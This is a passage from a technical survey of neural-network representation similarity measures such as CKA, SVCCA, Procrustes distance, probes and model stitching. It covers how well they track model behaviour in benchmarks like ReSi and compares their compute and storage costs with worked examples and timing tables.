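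Almudévar and Ortega found the same one-way relationship in trained image classifiers. When two layers could each explain nearly all of the other's variance, stitching them almost always preserved more than 95% of the receiving network's accuracy. But stitching also often succeeded between layers that explained little of each other's variance. In their fully connected networks, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (0.91) closely tracked the variance explained by approximately orthogonal maps with uniform scaling, while SVCCA tracked it less well (0.65). A CKA score close to 1 is therefore better evidence about function than a low score, subject to the exceptions above.

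### Testing measures against probe accuracy

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examines whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect behaviour but not to other changes. It begins with two simple checks on BERT.

One check compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA and the Procrustes distance did better on this check.

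In the other check, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's directions of variance, starting with the weakest. They counted the change as detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than the same layer in a model with a different random start. They also trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Before any deletion, the probes on BERT's last layer were about 80% accurate, compared with 50% for chance.

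| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

This order matches how much weight each measure gives to strong directions. CKA takes the longest to detect the loss of weak directions, even though the probe relies on some of them.

For a more systematic test, they collected sets of representations that varied in layer, random start or number of deleted directions. In each set, they took the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference. They measured each other representation's distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. The table gives the results for language models. The last three rows use the whole model's accuracy on unusual test sentences instead of a probe's accuracy.

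| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted directions | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
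| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The Procrustes distance had the highest overall average and never ranked last, but its lead was small and it had the sole top score on only one of the six tests. On image classifiers, its average was 0.303, slightly below CKA's 0.307. Ding and colleagues recommend it for its consistency.

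Correlations were highest in tests that changed the layer or deleted directions. Depth affects both the distance and the probe's accuracy, so a measure could score well in the first two rows just by tracking depth. Correlations were much lower when the models differed only in their random starts, and no measure correlated well in the last two rows.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran a much broader comparison, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. The graph networks classify the nodes of a graph using the connections between them. Two of the benchmark's six tests compare similarity scores with behaviour:

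- **Accuracy:** do networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy?
- **Predictions:** do they give more similar predictions on individual inputs?

The other four construct cases with a presumed right answer:

- **Random labels:** can the measure separate networks trained with different shares of random labels?
- **Shortcuts:** can it separate networks trained on data in which an artificial cue reveals the label more or less often?
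- **Augmentation:** can it separate networks trained with different amounts of alteration to their inputs?
- **Layer order:** does similarity within a network fall as layers get further apart?

The benchmark uses each network's last hidden layer in every test except the test of layer order. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which applies the two behavioural tests to new measures, explains that this layer's representations stay close to the observed behaviour because the layer feeds directly into the classifier. The results may not carry over to middle layers.

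No similarity measure ranked first in all three domains. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, the overlap between two layers' sets of nearest neighbours, was best for vision. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

The table shows rank correlations for the two behavioural tests on one network and dataset from each field: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Positive values mean that more similar representations tended to occur with more similar behaviour.

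| Measure | Accuracy: graph | Accuracy: language | Accuracy: vision | Predictions: graph | Predictions: language | Predictions: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| GULP | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

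Most measures tracked individual predictions better than they tracked overall accuracy, which can be equal in networks that make different mistakes. Each correlation comes from only ten networks with different random seeds, so small differences between measures mean little.

GULP did badly on BERT although it is defined in terms of predictions. Its results there were close to PWCCA's, as one would expect if the ridge penalty was small. Klabunde and colleagues did not explore different settings for each measure, so GULP might have done better with a larger penalty.

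Preparing the activations differently can matter as much as choosing a different measure. The benchmark includes two versions of the Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether they first scale each activation matrix to the same overall size. On the graph network, the version with scaling had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in predictions, while the version without it had a correlation of −0.18.

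### Telling families of models apart

Some newer evaluations instead test whether a measure can separate known groups. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests whether a measure gives higher scores to models from the same family than to models from different ones. Measures that allow only restricted maps between layers separated the families better than those that allow more flexible maps, and measures that fit no map at all also did well. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* applies a similar test to models grouped by architecture and training method. For brain recordings, it tests whether responses from the same region match across individuals and differ from those of other regions. Combining several kinds of measure improved the separation between groups.

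This standard favors measures that are sensitive to how a model was built, which can conflict with tracking what the model does. If two model families learn to solve a task in the same way, a measure that gives them a high similarity score reflects their function correctly but does worse on the test. An unrestricted linear map is especially likely to do worse for this reason, because it ignores every difference that a linear probe could undo.

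## What each method costs to run

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA as a method that needs little compute compared with methods that train an auxiliary network for each comparison. Whether this is true depends on the auxiliary model. A linear probe may need less compute than the alternative similarity scores, while a stitching layer trained on the task can need tens of thousands of times as much as a single score.

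Each method requires running the network to collect activations, storing them, and fitting the auxiliary model or computing the score. The total compute and storage also depend on how many layers or pairs of layers are covered and how often the work is repeated with other random seeds and settings.

### Collecting and storing activations

Every method has to run the network on the inputs at least once. Gradient descent goes through the data many times, but a network that has finished training would repeat the same calculation on each pass. Alain and Bengio therefore suggest saving its activations to disk. Their ResNet-50 processed about 100 images per second, but they could load the saved activations of 6,000 images per second. At these speeds, training a probe for 100 passes over a million images would take nearly 12 days if the network ran each time. Running it once and loading the activations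 100 times would take about seven and a half hours.

Disk space limits how many activations a researcher can save. The last block of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, or 100,352 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, a million images take up about 400 gigabytes, or 8 gigabytes if the researcher first averages each channel over the grid. A language model with 32 layers of width 4,096 produces about 260 gigabytes per million tokens at two bytes per number. Saved activations also correspond only to the exact inputs that produced them, so a researcher who wants to crop or flip the images differently on each pass has to save several versions or run the network again.

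Probes, maps and closed-form measures can all work from the same saved activations. Task-loss matching can reuse saved activations only from the source network. The receiving network's later layers have to run again on every pass because training the stitching layer changes their input.

The probe can also take up a lot of space. Alain and Bengio found that one probe on the widest layers of Inception v3 could need several gigabytes, more than the whole network. Keeping 1,000 activations per layer reduces a probe for 1,000 classes to a million weights, or 4 megabytes.

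### Counting operations

Computation is often measured in multiply-adds, each one multiplication followed by one addition. Suppose a layer has d units and we record its activations on n inputs.

- A covariance matrix, or the cross-covariance of two layers of equal width, takes n·d² multiply-adds. Decomposing it takes a multiple of d³.
- A linear probe for C classes takes n·d·C per pass to compute its scores, and as much again to compute the gradient.
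- Task-loss matching runs every input through the receiving network's later layers and sends the gradient back through them. If those layers take F multiply-adds per input, training for E passes takes about 2·E·n·F.

A probe needs one fit per layer and task, while maps, stitching layers and similarity scores need one per pair of layers, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Almudévar and Ortega divided a ResNet-20 into 10 layers and a MobileNetV3 into 13, so comparing the two took 130 stitching layers. They also stitched each of the 43 layers in their three largest ResNets to itself and to every other, which took 43², or 1,849, stitching layers. Probing the same three networks would take 43 probes per task.

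### An example with 20 layers and 50 checkpoints

Suppose a researcher saves 50 checkpoints of a 20-layer network during training, the last being the finished network. They want to compare every layer at every checkpoint with every layer of the finished network. This involves 1,000 sets of activations and 20,000 pairs of layers. Assume that the number of images, n, is 10,000, that each layer has 512 units, and that the whole network takes 5 × 10⁸ multiply-adds per image, with half of them, on average, after the join.

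The table also assumes 10 classes and 100 passes for the probes, 30 passes for the stitching layers, and 10·d³ for each decomposition in CCA. The last column gives the time on a processor that sustains 10¹³ multiply-adds per second.

| Step | Multiply-adds for one | Number | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 5 × 10¹² per checkpoint | 50 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 25 seconds |
| Linear probe | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 1 second |
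| Linear CKA | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 20,000 | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 6 seconds |
| CCA | 4.0 × 10⁹ | 20,000 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 8 seconds |
| Least-squares map | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 20,000 | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 6 seconds |
| Testing each map in a stitched network | 2.5 × 10¹² | 20,000 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 hours |
| Task-loss matching | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 20,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 days |

The totals for CKA, CCA and the maps include each layer's own covariance matrix, which the researcher needs to compute only once. Real programs run more slowly because they also spend time moving data and starting many small calculations.

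Training one probe takes about four times as many operations as computing one CKA score, but the researcher needs only a twentieth as many probes as CKA scores. Once the probes are trained, checking how often two of them agree takes almost no computation. Collecting the activations takes more computation than training all the probes or computing all the CKA scores, so in this example the amount of computation is no reason to prefer either method.

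Training a single stitching layer on the task takes about 57,000 times as many operations as computing a CKA score. Fitting the layer by least squares avoids most of these operations, but measuring the stitched network's accuracy still requires running 10,000 images through the later layers, which takes about 900 times as many operations as the fit.

### When the ranking changes

Let k be the number of finished layers with which the researcher compares each set of activations. The probes then take fewer operations than the cross-covariances for CKA if

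$$2\,C\,E < k\,d$$

where E is the number of passes. In the example, the left side is 2,000 and the right side is 10,240. With 1,000 classes instead of 10, the left side rises to 200,000, and the probes take about 20 times as many operations as CKA. If the researcher compares each layer only with its own final state, k is 1, and the 10-class probes take about four times as many operations as the cross-covariances.

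Repeating runs can also change how the methods rank by compute. Five random seeds and a control task multiply the compute for the probes by ten, which puts them above CKA in the example. Measuring description length need not add much. If each block doubles the amount of data sent so far, the successive fits together take about as much compute as one fit on all the data. Closed-form measures need no random seeds, but correcting them for chance takes extra runs. The 200 shuffles that Gröger and colleagues use would raise the number of CKA scores from 20,000 to about 4 million.

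Compute grows faster with layer width for CCA and CKA than for probes. With n inputs and a layer of width d, the compute for a covariance grows with n·d², while the compute for a probe grows only linearly with d. CCA also needs more inputs as layers get wider, since it fails when units outnumber inputs. If the researcher keeps 20 inputs per unit, n·d² becomes 20·d³, so doubling the width multiplies the compute by eight.

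The compute needed for task-loss matching depends mainly on where the join is. At the first layer of the example network, it is about twice the average. Just before the final classifier, it falls to about 1.6 × 10¹¹, roughly a thousandth of the average, because almost no layers follow the join. But stitching there is equivalent to training a linear probe, so choosing fewer pairs is usually a more useful way to reduce compute. Stitching each layer only to its own final state, at five checkpoints, takes 100 stitching layers and about 25 minutes at the assumed speed.

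In large language models, running the model accounts for most of the computation in the less demanding methods. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10⁹ multiply-adds per token, while a cross-covariance between two layers of width 4,096 takes 1.7 × 10⁷. Running the model once therefore takes as much computation as comparing about 480 pairs of layers, which is nearly all of the 496 pairs of different layers in a 32-layer model. Thirty passes of task-loss matching halfway through the model would take as much computation as running the whole model 30 times.

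### Measured running times

Klabunde and colleagues timed each comparison in the ReSi benchmark, and the table gives the average times in seconds. SmolLM2 is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. IMD compares the overall shape, or topology, of two sets of points.

| Measure | BERT | SmolLM2 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.11 | 0.42 | 5.2 | 110 |
| Procrustes | 0.79 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
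| Linear regression | 0.71 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| Jaccard | 1.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| SVCCA | 3.1 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 23.0 |
| PWCCA | 3.9 | 19.7 | 1.2 | 26.4 |
| RSA | 8.5 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 60.5 |
| IMD | 164 | 113 | 742 | 4,232 |

At the BERT speeds, 20,000 comparisons would take 38 minutes with CKA, 17 hours with SVCCA and 38 days with IMD, so a measure that needs no training can still be slow. Linear regression, which fits a map between the layers, was faster than SVCCA on three of these four networks.

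Klabunde and colleagues describe the times as broad estimates, because they used different machines and averaged over datasets of different sizes. On ResNet-101, the Procrustes distance was 20 times faster than CKA, although it should take longer because it needs the same cross-covariance plus a decomposition. The cause is probably the software or the way it prepared the activations.

Only overall figures are available for stitching. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity computed around 40,000 stitching layers, including 22,880 to test whether each measure picks out the right layer. The whole project took more than 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor (GPU), or about 20 minutes per stitching layer. This average probably overstates the time needed for stitching, because the total also covers 60 trained networks, 130 detectors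 for unusual activations, 3,590 probes and preliminary experiments. To save computing time on ImageNet, they trained the stitching layers for five passes instead of 30. Those results are less certain because longer training might have found better stitching layers.

The time needed to train a probe also depends on the layer. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) trained linear classifiers at four layers of a ResNet-50 as the network learned CIFAR-100. It reports that when probe training stopped as soon as the probe no longer improved, probes took less time later in the network's training because the classes were easier to separate. Probes on layers nearer the input were generally faster because those layers had fewer dimensions. Assuming a fixed number of passes, as in the example above, therefore overestimates the training time for some layers and may allow too few passes for others.

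### Saving computation on wide layers

The example assumes 512 units per layer, but a convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536. Its covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 gigabytes.

One solution for maps between such layers is to limit which positions can influence each other. Lenc and Vedaldi timed this on an older, hand-designed image representation that describes the edges in each cell of a grid. They fitted sparse maps to predict how the representation changes when the image is rotated or resized. The table gives the fitting time in seconds for maps that use five inputs per prediction.

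| Cells that each prediction can draw on | 3-by-3 grid | 5-by-5 grid | 7-by-7 grid | 9-by-9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.67 | 12.21 | 82.49 | 281.18 |
| The nearest 3-by-3 block | 1.23 | 3.90 | 7.81 | 13.04 |

The largest grid has nine times as many cells as the smallest, and fitting took 168 times as long without the limit but only 11 times as long with it. The limited maps also made the best predictions in a test with rotated images. These maps were not stitching layers, but most stitching layers use 1-by-1 convolutions, which apply the same idea more strictly by using a single position.

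To run CCA on two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues treat every position as a separate input. The activation matrix has one column per channel, so the covariance matrix for 64 channels is only 64 by 64. This assumes that the same position in both layers responds to the same part of the image, which is not generally true of different layers. Comparing different layers therefore requires one column for each position in each channel, which makes the matrices too large to handle directly.

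Raghu and colleagues solve this with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's grid as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. If shifting an image is equally likely in every direction, the correlation between two positions depends only on the distance and direction between them. Different wave patterns are then uncorrelated, so CCA can compare the channels one pattern at a time. The transform acts like a rotation, so the canonical correlations don't change.

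For c channels on an m-by-m grid, this replaces one covariance matrix of width c·m² with m² separate matrices of width c. Raghu and colleagues estimate that the computation for the matrix operations falls from about (c·m²)^2.5 to m²·c^2.5, a factor of m³. With 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, that factor is about 33,000, and the number of covariance entries falls from 4.3 billion to 4.2 million. The separate matrices can also be processed in parallel.

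The method is exact only if the dataset contains every shifted version of each image and the convolutions wrap around at the edges. Ordinary datasets and networks don't meet these conditions. But Raghu and colleagues found that the transformed covariance matrix for one channel of an ImageNet ResNet was close to diagonal even without shifted images, so the error may often be small.

### CKA in small batches

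CKA has a memory problem of its own, because the usual calculation needs the activations for the whole dataset at once. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, solved this by splitting the data into small batches. For each batch i, they calculate H(X_i, Y_i), the dot product of the two layers' centred tables of similarities between inputs, without the diagonals. They average this over all k batches before taking the ratio:

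$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(X_i, Y_i)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(X_i, X_i)}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(Y_i, Y_i)}}$$

H includes the same correction as debiased CKA, so the score doesn't depend on the batch size. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average of H approaches its value for the full dataset as the number of random divisions into batches increases. They used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times.

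For a layer with 65,536 units, the activations for 10,000 images take up 2.6 gigabytes, while those for a batch of 256 take up 67 megabytes. Batches also reduce the computation needed for the similarity tables, since the full table has 100 million entries and all the batch tables from ten passes have about 26 million. But the network has to run ten times unless the activations are on disk. In the 20-layer example, this would raise the computation for collecting activations from 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, an increase far larger than the savings on the scores. Small batches are therefore useful mainly when the activations don't fit in memory.

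### Probes and maps without gradient descent

A researcher can also fit a linear probe by ridge regression. The formula is the same as for a ridge map between layers, but the target matrix contains 1 for each input's correct class and 0 elsewhere. In the example, a 10-class ridge probe takes about 2.7 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, a quarter as many as gradient descent. Nearly all of them are used to compute the layer's covariance matrix, which doesn't depend on the labels, so a second set of labels, such as a control task, adds only about 5 × 10⁷. With 1,000 classes, the ridge probe takes about 8 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, compared with 10¹² for gradient descent, so probes again take less computation than CKA.

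Ridge regression takes less compute than training a probe with cross-entropy, but it minimises squared error, so its outputs are not probabilities and it may classify some inputs differently. A researcher who needs description length or usable information would still have to train a probe that outputs probabilities.

Direct matching offers a similar saving for stitching layers, because all the maps from one source layer can share its covariance matrix. A stitching layer also often needs few images, since it applies the same map at every position. Balogh and Jelasity used only 100 images per stitching layer. Their small vision transformer represents each image with 65 tokens, which gives 6,500 equations for each output unit's 193 unknowns. But tokens from the same image are correlated, so these equations provide less information than 6,500 independent ones would.

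### Which auxiliary models are expensive?

Raghu and colleagues' claim about compute is mostly wrong for linear probes, because each probe is trained on one layer and doesn't need retraining for each comparison. SVCCA can still take slightly less compute if the researcher reduces each layer only once. If 100 of the 512 directions hold 99% of the variance, the whole 20-layer example takes about 7 × 10¹² multiply-adds with SVCCA and 10¹³ with 10-class probes. Both are small compared with the compute needed to run the network. Probes need much more compute than SVCCA only with many classes, very wide layers or many repeated fits, and ridge regression removes much of that difference.

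The computation needed to fit a map depends on the penalty. An unrestricted least-squares map takes about as much computation as a CKA score. The sparse maps of Li and colleagues need iterative training, which at 100 passes takes about 5 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds in the example, 200 times as many as a cross-covariance.

The claim is right about stitching layers trained on the task. Direct matching makes the fitting cheap, but testing the stitched network remains expensive.

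Larger auxiliary models can take far more compute than any linear one. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) studies models that put another model's activations into words. It estimates that training a logistic probe took 1 GPU-hour, while training Llama 3 models to reconstruct inputs from activations took 96 GPU-hours in one setting and 192 in another. These figures are lower bounds because they assume that every experiment worked the first time.
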